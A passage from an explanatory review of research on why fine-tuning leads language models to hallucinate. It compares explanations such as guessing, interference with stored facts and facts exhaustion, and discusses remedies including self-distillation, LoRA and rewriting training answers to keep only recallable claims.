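The planted errors did not spread. But little in an actor's life story depends on whether he was born a year later, and the altered sentences were still 83% accurate. An error about who somebody is could do far more damage. After the model in Becker and colleagues' study wrongly described Maja Jager as a singer, it invented a breakthrough, a Eurovision entry and some albums to fit. The experiment rules out a general build-up of small errors, but not a series of errors that follows from a mistake about who someone is.

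The second explanation, long context, is that a model becomes less accurate because it has more text to take into account. Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections. The first covered early life or personal life in 100 to 500 words. They scored only the second, which always covered the person's career in 200 words. Its precision hardly changed, going from 92.5% after a short section on early life to 92.3% after one of about 400 words. When the first section covered personal life, precision rose from 92.5% to 92.8%.

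The remaining possibility was facts exhaustion, the idea that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and must then turn to details it is less sure of. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having the model write about a person's early life and career in two ways. In the first, it wrote 400 words on each topic in separate answers. In the second, it wrote two answers, each with 200 words on each topic, in opposite orders. Both methods produced 400 words per topic, but the first required the model to write twice as much about one topic within a single answer.

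Precision was 86.0% when each answer covered one topic and 88.3% when it covered both. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%, and the gap was similar for the third pair. Neither of the other explanations accounts for this, since all the answers were about equally long. The planted-error test results also fit, because the original first sentences, where a model would naturally put the facts it is most likely to get right, were 97.1% accurate and the rest only 90.8%.

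The evidence for facts exhaustion is indirect, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because they couldn't inspect GPT-4o's knowledge. One of their examples fits this explanation poorly. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, the model correctly wrote that he was Chief Justice of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh from February 2010, but in the 200-word version it dated his appointment to 2009. The model hadn't run out of knowledge about the appointment. Some of the extra errors in long answers may come from rewording a known fact.

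### How much an extra claim is worth

A fall in precision doesn't make the longer answer worse for everybody. Suppose that a 100-word biography contains 12 claims and a 500-word one contains 60. These counts are assumptions, but Zhao and colleagues' precision figures then give:

| Answer | Claims | Precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 12 | 94.5% | 11.3 | 0.7 |
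| 500 words | 60 | 90.5% | 54.3 | 5.7 |
| Added by the longer answer | 48 | 89.5% | 43.0 | 5.0 |

Someone preparing to interview the person would probably want the long answer. It offers 43 more true claims to follow up, and an interviewer can check the doubtful ones. Somebody writing an obituary in a hurry should prefer the short one. If every claim is equally likely to be right and the errors are independent, the 12-claim answer has about a 51% chance of containing no errors at all. The 60-claim answer has a chance of about one in 400. (In reality, errors cluster around the people a model knows least about, so more of the long answers will be free of errors than that.)

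The choice depends on how much a false claim costs compared with the value of a true one. If a true claim is worth 1 point and a false one costs $c$ points, extra claims with precision $p$ are worth having when

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad c < \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For GPT-4o's extra claims, $p$ is 0.895 and the limit is about 8.5. The longer biography is therefore better for any reader who would accept one false claim for every eight true ones. Kang and colleagues used rewards of +2 for a true claim and −3 for a false one, which correspond to a $c$ of only 1.5, so a model trained with them should write the longer biography.

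The same calculation gives a very different result for weaker models. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna made about 29 more claims per biography than Alpaca. About 12 of them were true and 17 false, so the limit on $c$ is about 0.7. Readers who mind a false claim as much as they value a true one are better off with Alpaca's shorter biographies.

This also changes how to read the experts' comparison of the LIMA models. GPT-4o's 500-word biographies contain 5.7 false claims on average, so most of them would count as answers that invented facts as they ran on, even though nine-tenths of their claims are true. That category held 32.5% of the pairs, but Ghosh and colleagues would have had to count the claims to find out how much true information the long answers added, and so whether they were worse for a reader.

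### Training on the longest answers

Developers have had good reasons to train on long answers. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on only the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard training sets such as Alpaca. They reasoned that long answers contain more for a model to learn and are harder to overfit, so a model is less likely to memorize them without learning anything general.

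This simple rule beat two more careful selection methods when GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 judged the results. The two methods were LIMA, which used hand-picked examples, and AlpaGasus, which kept the Alpaca answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest for quality. In a further step, a language model explained what was wrong with each answer and then improved its style, structure and level of detail.

Model judges often prefer long answers, so the result could just reflect answer length. *Long Is More for Alignment* examines this possibility by comparing the models' answers to 1,030 new instructions. LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as the 1,000 longest from Alpaca, yet the models trained on the two sets wrote answers of similar length. Length therefore can't explain why the judges preferred one model to the other. This argument doesn't apply to AlpaGasus, because the model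 trained on Alpaca's longest answers wrote longer answers than the models trained on AlpaGasus or the full Alpaca set.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because a higher rating from GPT-4 is weak evidence of accuracy and developers have moved on to far larger training sets. Its one finding that remains useful, which Ghosh and colleagues' measurements support, is that the length of the training answers only roughly predicts the length of a model's own answers. Llama 2's answers were less than half as long as the training answers when it was trained on LIMA, but about 50% longer than them when it was trained on Alpaca, whose answers are much shorter.

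### Training on very short answers

The opposite extreme, training on very short answers, can be worse. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three finished chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One set of facts came from documents on energy and engineering, and the other from biomedical articles published between May and August 2026, after the models' release. Each set had 9,600 questions, with answers averaging about 30 tokens. The same models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340 tokens.

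After a single pass through either set, the models had learned some of the facts, but they had also largely stopped writing at length. These are the average results for the three models and two sets of facts:

| Test | Fall in accuracy, in points | Typical answer before | Typical answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 44.9 | 190 words | 20 words |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 36.0 | 122 words | 54 words |
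| HumanEval+ (programming) | 30.5 | 46 words | 23 words |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 28.0 | 242 words | 42 words |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.4 | none | none |

The researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the listed options, so the model didn't have to write anything. Scores barely changed after the training, which suggests that the models kept most of their general knowledge but no longer tended to write answers that used it. One IFEval prompt asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote. Before the training, one model wrote a suitable 155-word letter. Afterwards it replied, "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." This reply is not a letter, and its capital P breaks the lowercase instruction.

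In mathematics, much of what the short answers left out was the working. Writing out the steps helps a model reach the right answer, as it did with the price of the pastries. A model whose answers shrink from 242 words to 42 has little room to do this, so it makes more mistakes. Some of the loss also came from formatting. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of answers in which the scoring program could not find a final answer rose from 6% to 45%.

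Shi and colleagues used several methods to train 60 versions of the models and found that the more a version shortened its answers, the more accuracy it tended to lose, with a rank correlation between 0.77 and 0.84 on three of the tests. But answers much longer than the original model's also failed more often. On questions the original model got right, the failure rate was lowest, at under 20%, when the new answer was within a quarter of the original length. A large change in length in either direction seems to be a sign that a model has moved away from a way of answering that worked.

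Their remedy was to have each model rehearse its own longer answers while it learned the short ones. Before training, the model answered 9,600 general instructions once. The training loss then became

$$L = L_{\text{facts}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{rehearsal}},$$

where $L_{\text{facts}}$ is the usual loss on the new facts. $L_{\text{rehearsal}}$ is the average KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the current model's, measured at every position in the saved answers.

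With rehearsal, scores on the five tests fell by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 28.1 without it, and the typical IFEval answer kept 85% of its original length. The models learned the new facts just as well with rehearsal. Their accuracy on questions about those facts, as judged by three language models, rose by 15.5 points with rehearsal and 15.2 without it. LoRA without rehearsal was a poorer compromise. It halved the fall on the general tests, but the models learned only about a third as much.

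The source of the rehearsed answers mattered as well as their length. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the models copied somebody else's answers to the same general instructions, compared with 3.1 points when they copied their own with the same loss. On MATH-500, copying somebody else's answers left the models' solutions at their original length but still lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, so length by itself did not preserve accuracy. All three models were small, and the study didn't test whether shortening made them more or less likely to invent facts on other subjects.

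Ghosh and colleagues also shortened the training answers in LIMA-Simple, yet GPT-4 rated the resulting model as more helpful. The LIMA-Simple answers were still several times as long as the 30-token ones, and the questions were varied. Ghosh and colleagues told GPT-4 to leave answers with code or summaries unchanged. Shi and colleagues trained their models only on factual questions with brief replies, and the models learned to reply briefly to everything.

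### When copied detail helps

Detail is most useful when it helps the model reach the answer, as the steps of a calculation do, or when the user asked for it, as with the letter. In these cases, a model benefits from imitating longer answers even if it learns no new facts from them. A developer who cuts all training answers to a sentence or two to prevent hallucination will lose this benefit.

Additional facts are different, because each has to be true on its own. They help when the model gets enough of them right for the reader's purpose. GPT-4o did so on most biographies, but the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna did not. Spreading the facts over several topics also helps. At the same total length, GPT-4o was 2 to 3 points more accurate when it wrote a moderate amount about two parts of a person's life than when it wrote a lot about one.

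Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend matching the depth of the training answers to what the model already knows. A model can't learn to make that adjustment from answers of uniform length, or even learn to answer a simple question briefly. LIMA's makers had deliberately left out short forum answers. When Ghosh and colleagues asked the model trained on LIMA for the smallest breed of dog, it listed nine breeds or types as ones people consider small, including Labrador retrievers, but didn't identify the smallest. The model trained on LIMA-Simple named the Chihuahua.

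Training on shorter answers helps much less when a model is wrong from its first sentence. Cutting Maja Jager's biography to one sentence would have removed most of its 21 false claims, but that sentence would still have called her a Swedish singer, when she is a Danish archer.

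## Whether the errors come from guessing or from forgetting

A model that calls Maja Jager a Swedish singer may never have learned who she is. It may also have learned this before fine-tuning and then lost it, or it may still have the fact stored but fail to produce it. The invented biography would look the same in every case, so telling these explanations apart requires experiments.

If the errors come from guessing, they should occur mostly on unfamiliar subjects. If they come from forgetting, the model should also miss questions it used to answer, especially those that resemble the new material. A third possibility is that a model can hold only a limited number of facts, so new ones replace old ones. The losses should then grow with the number of new facts and affect stored facts of every kind.

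### Invented places with familiar and unfamiliar names

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tests these explanations against each other. Zorik Gekhman also led the 2024 study that favored guessing, and the new study first replicated its main result with smaller open models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could reliably answer and 8,000 it could not, and held out other questions it could reliably answer. Accuracy on the held-out questions peaked at 93% in the first pass or two through the data, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

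They then made up places and assigned each to a real country. They named some by combining pieces of real names, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and gave the others random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The number of new places ranged from 1,000 to a million, and the model learned all of them in every run. With a million places that had realistic names, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points, however many places there were.

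This is strong evidence against the idea that new facts do harm simply by using up the model's capacity. A million random identifiers should take up at least as much capacity as a million made-up names, yet they did hardly any harm. Changing the answers also made little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented or random ones, the model still lost 38 to 41 points after training on a million name-like places, and about 4 after training on a million identifiers.

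They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a recombined name with pieces of an identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the base model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

| Names of the 10,000 new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
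|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues argue that guessing can't easily explain these results, because the model saw the same number of unfamiliar answers in each case. That rules out a habit of guessing at everything, but a more selective habit could produce the same pattern. Kang and colleagues' models guessed blindly only on unfamiliar questions. A model trained on identifiers like Loc_fcfb46ee might likewise learn to guess only when it sees a name of that kind, which no real city has. A model that learned to guess from realistic names like Bergadena could easily extend the habit to real cities like Milan.

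The timing of the errors is harder to explain by guessing. A guess lowers the training loss only until the model has learned the right answer, so training should encourage guessing most early on. But accuracy on known facts was highest early on and fell as the model learned the new facts.

### Why a similar name does more harm

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory, which links a representation of each subject (its key, $k$) to an output direction for each answer ($u$). Suppose that the model takes one training step on a new subject $j$ with the answer $a_j$. The score of any answer $y$ to the same question about a stored subject $h$ then changes by about

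$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle \times \rho_{jh}, \qquad \rho_{jh} = \langle k_j, k_h\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\bar u_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction for the new subject. The angle brackets measure how closely two directions agree. The first factor measures how strongly the step pushes the answer $y$. The second, $\rho_{jh}$, is the overlap between the two subjects, which determines how much of the push reaches the stored fact. The formula has the same structure as Ren and Sutherland's, but here the overlap is between the subjects' names rather than whole questions.

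For example, suppose that Italy leads Greece by 2 points among the model's answers for Milan. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score by 3 points for Bergadena. If Milan's overlap with Bergadena is 0.7, Greece gains 2.1 points for Milan and overtakes Italy. If the overlap were 0.1, as it might be with an identifier, Greece would gain only 0.3 points. (These numbers are made up, and a single new fact would normally do far less.)

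Over many new facts, the pushes partly cancel out because they favor different countries. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of losing a fact as

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j \rho_{jh}^2,$$

where $m_h$ is the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the representations, and $g$ is a decreasing function. So a fact is safer if the model was confident of it, and in more danger if the new subjects are numerous or similar.

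The formula ranks the four kinds of name in the table correctly, and Kaplan and colleagues claim only that it predicts rankings. It does less well when the number of facts also varies. If we use the table's similarities as overlaps, $\sqrt{S_h}$ is about 450 for a million identifiers and 71 for 10,000 recombined names. The identifiers should therefore do more harm, but the model lost at most 4 points with the identifiers and 10.3 with the names. Perhaps all the representations share a large common part that raises every similarity without causing interference. Either way, the experiments support the importance of overlap better than they support this formula.

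### Testing the explanation with remedies

If learning new facts causes the losses, a model that can't learn them should keep its old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by freezing parts of the model. They also tried several ways to limit the losses while still letting the model learn new facts. All the results below come from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the original mixture of real facts.

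| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Two of the three matrices in each feed-forward layer | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with a penalty on weight changes | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
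| All weights, known facts only | none to learn | 95.8% |

When only its attention layers were trained, the model learned to answer in the right format but learned almost none of the new facts and kept nearly all its old ones. Among the partly frozen versions, those that learned more new facts lost more known ones. But in the two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training the whole attention block did not prevent the losses, so Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single type of attention matrix.

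Self-distillation is more useful when a developer wants the model to learn the new facts. The researchers first train the model for one pass on known facts, which teaches it the format, and save a copy. They then train it on all the facts with a penalty that keeps its next-token probabilities close to the saved copy's, similar to the penalty in Shi and colleagues' rehearsal method. Here the penalty applies to the training answers themselves, so the model doesn't need a separate set of answers to rehearse. The model learned nearly as many new facts as before, but accuracy on known facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 under ordinary training.

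Penalizing weight changes directly did little good, so the distillation penalty doesn't work by keeping the weights close to where they were. In a further test with 10,000 name-like places, Kaplan and colleagues applied the distillation penalty only to the 76 tokens to which the saved copy gave the highest probability at each position. The loss of known facts was about 3 points, compared with 10 when they chose 76 tokens at random. Fine-tuning apparently needs to preserve the model's ranking of plausible answers, such as Italy over Greece.

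The self-distilled model trained on the same 8,000 confident answers to questions it couldn't answer. It learned most of them and still correctly answered most of the questions it already knew. Training a model on answers beyond its knowledge therefore doesn't necessarily make it get known questions wrong. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test whether the model would still guess and invent a career for an unfamiliar archer.

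They tried the remedies on ordinary instruction data, fine-tuning the same small model on 15,000 Alpaca examples for five passes. They compared its accuracy on facts it had reliably known before fine-tuning, and had another model judge its answers to 200 instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

| Training | Known facts, before | Known facts, after | AlpacaEval preference rate |
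|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.0% | no training | 38.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.1% | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 81.7% | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Kaplan and colleagues emphasize that the ordinary model fell 7.4 points from a peak of 86.9% after the third pass. That drop is 17 of the 229 test questions, but the model ended only six questions below where it started. Although the self-distilled model was clearly better on known facts by the end, forgetting from five passes of ordinary instruction tuning seems modest. The differences of 2 or 3 points on AlpacaEval are close to the variation between repeated tests of the same model.

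### Why LoRA helped in one study and hardly at all in another

LoRA prevented about 5 of the 15 points of loss at rank 64, and about 3 at rank 16. This seems hard to reconcile with the 2024 study by Ghosh and colleagues, in which LoRA models received higher factuality grades than fully fine-tuned ones at every size of Llama 2.

The two studies stopped training at very different stages. Ghosh and colleagues trained LoRA models at rank 8 for three passes, and the models learned little beyond the style of the answers. Kaplan and colleagues trained theirs until they had learned about 95% of the new facts. This took longer than with full fine-tuning, but by then LoRA had done most of the same damage. So LoRA seems to protect a model's knowledge mainly by slowing the learning of new facts, and that protection runs out if training continues. Ghosh and colleagues also used a high learning rate for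 full fine-tuning, which probably made LoRA look better by comparison.

Earlier work on code and mathematics had similar results. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that, on a measure of abilities from before fine-tuning, models fine-tuned on programming instructions scored 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. In mathematics, models trained with LoRA at the higher rank of 256 forgot nearly as much as those with full fine-tuning, scoring 0.567 against 0.559.

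Slower learning can't fully explain why LoRA forgets less. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both do equally well on the new task. Kaplan and colleagues' LoRA models also kept a small advantage after learning as many facts as the fully fine-tuned one. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* also describes cases in which LoRA forgot more, depending on the learning rate and on alpha, a setting that scales the added matrices, so developers who use LoRA still have to check what the model has lost.

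### Removing what the base model can't recall

Becker and colleagues approached the problem from the training answers. Recall Rewrite is the method behind their rewritten versions of the volunteers' answers. It uses GPT-5 mini for every step except the third:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, and set aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions or inferences from the prompt.
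2. Write five questions about each remaining claim, in different wordings.
3. Have the base model answer each question twice.
4. Check whether each reply supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. Keep the claim if at least two questions produced a supporting reply and no more than two produced a contradicting one.
6. Rewrite the answer without the rejected claims, or replace it with a refusal if too little is left.

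One volunteer correctly identified a lyric as part of the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". All ten of the base model's replies attributed it to U2's "Beautiful Day", so the rewritten answer was a refusal. Another volunteer wrote that groundhogs eat up to a pound of vegetation a day. The base model's replies all contradicted this, and the rewriter changed the figure to "a modest amount". According to Becker and colleagues, both original claims were true, so the method removes claims outside the base model's knowledge even when they are correct.

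The whole process cost about $44 for 3,468 examples, and it makes mistakes. It removed the claim that Warsaw became the Polish–Lithuanian capital in 1596 because three of the ten replies named the wrong city, even though nine gave the right year. It also turned 302 answers into refusals, including seven answers that had not lost any claims. One of those seven answered a logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food could have eaten pizza.

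Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with two earlier methods. FLAME replaces the target answer with one written by the base model itself whenever the question calls for factual knowledge. UNIT keeps the original answer but removes the claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. The comparison also includes a variation on FLAME called Evidence Rewrite, which checks the base model's answers against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported claims. These are the results for 500 biographies, with the number of false claims worked out from the other columns:

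| Training answers | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite has the highest precision, but it also halves the number of true claims, and most of its gain comes from its refusals.

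UNIT's result is in some ways more impressive, because it removed nearly a third of the false claims and kept almost all the true ones, and the model hardly ever refused. Becker and colleagues also trained a version of Recall Rewrite with 100 refusals in the training data instead of 302. It reached 43.9% precision with 2,989 true claims, both lower than UNIT's. UNIT is the better choice for someone who wants a fuller biography. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage depends on teaching the model to refuse.

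FLAME is a useful test because the factual answers it trains on come from the base model. They should contain few claims to which that model assigns low probability, so training on them should barely disturb stored facts. If interference caused most of the errors in the biographies, FLAME should have reduced them, but the trained model made slightly more. Guessing explains this better, because a base model also writes plausible inventions in a confident tone, and training it to copy them can teach it to guess.

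### Changing only the share of known claims

Comparing the methods can't show exactly which change in the training answers mattered, because each method changes several things at once. Becker and colleagues therefore made three versions of the same training set. All had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, but each kept different claims that require knowledge. They tested the models on the biographies and on WildHalu, a set of 500 subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

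| Known share of those claims | Refusals, biographies | True claims, biographies | Precision, biographies | Precision, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

The model trained only on known claims was clearly more precise, though some of its lead on the biographies again came from refusing the harder ones. The other two models barely differed. If the share of known claims determined precision, the model with the intermediate share should have scored about halfway between the others.

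How Becker and colleagues built the sets may explain this. Take an answer with eight known claims and two unknown ones. The first set keeps the eight known claims, the second keeps two of each, and the third keeps the two unknown ones, so the second and third versions contain the same unknown claims. Since known claims outnumber unknown ones overall, this must be true of many answers in the data. The near-identical results suggest that the effect depends on how many unknown claims a model learns to copy, and that a few known claims alongside them don't undo it. The sets also differ in length, from 16.5 claims per answer in the first to 12.6 in the third. Becker and colleagues ran the test with only one base model.

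The refusals are the study's best evidence that the errors come from guessing. All three models trained on 302 refusals, but only one refused widely. The other two had also learned to state claims they couldn't recall, so their training answers didn't consistently show when to decline. Kang and colleagues found something similar when they attached "I don't know" to random questions.

The results were similar for questions about things that don't exist. On one set built around made-up words, the Recall Rewrite model refused 66.3% of the unanswerable questions, while the ordinary model refused 43.9%. But the Recall Rewrite model also refused more questions that it should have answered. When asked for a short joke about an IRS employee, it replied that it didn't have enough information. The rewriting step had turned the answers to some creative requests into refusals, and the model learned to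 copy them.

### Two studies of different errors

The two studies look as if they disagree, since Kaplan and colleagues attribute errors to interference and Becker and colleagues to learning to answer beyond one's knowledge. But they count different things:

| | Kaplan and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Short questions the model reliably answered before | Requests to describe people and other subjects, many of them obscure |
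| What counts as an error | A right answer that the model no longer gives | A false claim in a long answer |
| Whether training includes refusals | No | Yes, in some versions |
| What the test can't detect | Inventions about unfamiliar subjects | Whether the base model could have given the right answer |

Guessing and forgetting can therefore each explain different errors. A model could lose some of its knowledge of Milan and also learn to invent biographies, and each study would detect only one of these changes.

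Training only on known facts works in both studies, but it is a poor test of whether the errors come from guessing or from forgetting, because both explanations predict that it will work. It removes both the reward for guessing and the new facts that could interfere with old ones. Self-distillation and the random identifiers provide better evidence about lost facts, and FLAME about invented ones.

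Some of the false claims in Becker and colleagues' results may still come from forgetting or failed recall. When asked about Monocle3, the ordinary model described an implant for treating Parkinson's disease, while the model trained on rewritten answers correctly described software for analyzing gene activity in single cells. Both came from the same base model, and the rewriting only removes claims, so the base model probably already had this knowledge. The ordinary model did better on Glaceon, a character from the Pokémon games. It made 4 false claims, while the other model made 15, including that Glaceon has wings. To find out how often fine-tuning hides or destroys knowledge, Becker and colleagues would have to give the base model the same requests, with a few sample answers to show it the format.

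### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

A model may still retain a fact even when it gets wrong a question it used to answer correctly. Kaplan and colleagues accept that interference may impair a model's access to a fact without erasing it, which fits the recovery that Dang and colleagues saw when training ended with known facts.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that models hold but don't express. For each of about 1,700 questions, they drew 1,000 answers from a model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured knowledge as

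$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{number of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}.$$

If a question has two correct answers and five incorrect ones, there are ten pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. A score that ranks the correct answer higher in eight of them gives a $K_q$ of 0.8. The researchers compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. They had trained the classifier on other questions, so it could not have learned these answers itself.

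Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the internal scores revealed 40% more knowledge on average than the best output-based scores, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A researcher who reads only the model's answers would conclude that it had never learned those facts.

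Larger models have a similar problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding passage from the original page. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For instance, a model that can say where Oasis played their first gig should also be able to say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

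GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models when the study appeared, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Such models failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without writing out reasoning first. Obscurity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and could directly recall 84.6% of those it had stored. For the least visited pages, the figures were 94.5% and 63.3%. Reasoning before answering let models specialized in reasoning recover 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but far fewer of the facts they had apparently not stored.

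The original passage may sometimes help a model work out a fact it hasn't stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. More importantly, both studies tested finished chat models without comparing them with their base models, so they show that failed recall is common but don't show that fine-tuning causes it.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can make recall worse. Kaplan and colleagues also tested facts that the base model gave only some of the time. Ordinary training on new facts reduced accuracy on these from 64% to 43%, a larger fall than for well-known facts. Unexpectedly, the safest training set, which contained only well-known facts, also reduced accuracy on facts that the base model produced only occasionally and never as its first choice. Accuracy on these fell from about 16% to 4% or 5%, even though the training set had no new facts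 to interfere with the old ones. Perhaps practice on easy questions teaches a model to favor the answers it produces most readily.

Some of the claims that Recall Rewrite removes are presumably stored in the base model but hard to recall. Training on those claims might teach the model to guess, or it might make them easier to recall, and the experiments so far don't show which.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

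In most experiments, the same examples reward guessing and add new facts, so their effects are hard to tell apart. A better design would test each separately. A researcher could reward guessing without adding facts by training the model on questions about invented places with ordinary-looking names, and giving each place a different random country on every pass through the data. The model would have nothing stable to learn, but a confident guess would still lower its loss. To test the effect of new facts, the researcher could train the model on documents about the invented places, then fine-tune it only on questions it could already answer correctly, which would not reward guessing.

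Every version would need the same number of refusals, attached to questions the model can't answer, so that the model has an alternative to guessing. The researcher would then test the model on real places it used to know and on other invented places that never appeared in training.

| Training | If it teaches guessing | If it disturbs stored facts |
|---|---|---|
| A new random country on every pass | The model names countries for places that don't exist | The model still knows most real places |
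| Documents about invented places, then known questions only | The model declines to place them | The model gets real places wrong |

If both explanations are right, the first kind of training should mostly make the model invent facts, and the second should mostly make it forget facts it knew. Training on the random countries might also disturb some stored facts, since every training step changes the weights, but these changes should largely cancel out over many passes.

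The researcher could then check whether the lost facts were really gone. One way is to give the model the original passage about Milan, as Calderon and colleagues did with their facts, and see whether it completes the passage with Italy. Another is to train it briefly on other known places and ask about Milan again. If it then answers Italy, it must have kept the fact, because the new training never mentioned Milan.

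## Whether later training and newer models remove the errors

If a little training on familiar places can bring back a lost fact about Milan, the later stages of ordinary chat training, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, might also repair some of the damage from supervised fine-tuning. Most imitation experiments can't show whether they do, because they use small models and stop before those stages.

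### One model after each stage

The makers of Olmo 3 published a version of their 7-billion-parameter chat model from each training stage, so Becker and colleagues could compare the stages directly. They asked all three versions for the same 500 biographies and for descriptions of the 500 subjects in WildHalu, which cover areas such as computing, finance and geography. The numbers of false claims in the table were calculated from the number of true claims and the precision.

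| Test and stage | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 | 30.7% |
| Biographies, preference tuning | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 | 45.7% |
| Biographies, reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 | 51.8% |
| WildHalu, supervised fine-tuning | 7 | 6,939 | about 2,000 | 77.9% |
| WildHalu, preference tuning | 25 | 7,566 | about 2,300 | 76.6% |
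| WildHalu, reinforcement learning | 29 | 7,235 | about 2,000 | 78.5% |

Refusals alone can raise precision substantially. Becker and colleagues' ordinary Qwen model scored 36% over the whole list, but 49% on the people the more cautious model also described. A 13-point gain like this would explain most of Olmo's 15-point rise after preference tuning.

Refusals can't explain the whole change, because refusing doesn't add true claims. After preference tuning, Olmo made 592 more true claims while describing 191 fewer people, so it must have made at least 13% more true claims about the people it did describe. Some of this increase probably came from writing more, since the average biography grew from about 31 claims to 38. The average biography still contained about 21 false claims.

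Reinforcement learning reduced that number to about 17, with only 29 more refusals. If the only change had been these refusals, and the biographies they replaced had been of average length and entirely false, precision would have risen from 45.7% to about 50.6%, slightly below the measured 51.8%. So this stage probably removed some errors about people the model still described.

On WildHalu, where the model seldom refused, precision changed by less than 2 points. After all three training stages, the model made about 300 more true claims than after the first stage, and about the same number of false ones. Later training taught this model to decline questions about many obscure people, but did little to improve its accuracy on other subjects.

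More imitative data didn't remove the errors either. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the same Olmo base model on 3,468 volunteers' answers. It reached 37.3% precision on the biographies, compared with 30.7% for the official version after supervised fine-tuning on a far larger collection. When they trained a model only on claims it could recall, it scored 82.7% on WildHalu, higher than all three official versions. They didn't test whether preference tuning or reinforcement learning would add to that gain.

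Alibaba's finished chat version of Qwen3-4B did much better than the version trained on the volunteers' answers. In the biographies, it made 6,100 true claims and about 4,000 false ones, compared with 5,061 and about 9,000. It also refused 243 times, so its claims covered about half as many people. Becker and colleagues warn that the two models differ in their training data as well as in the later training stages, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

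### False claims in a model's own reasoning

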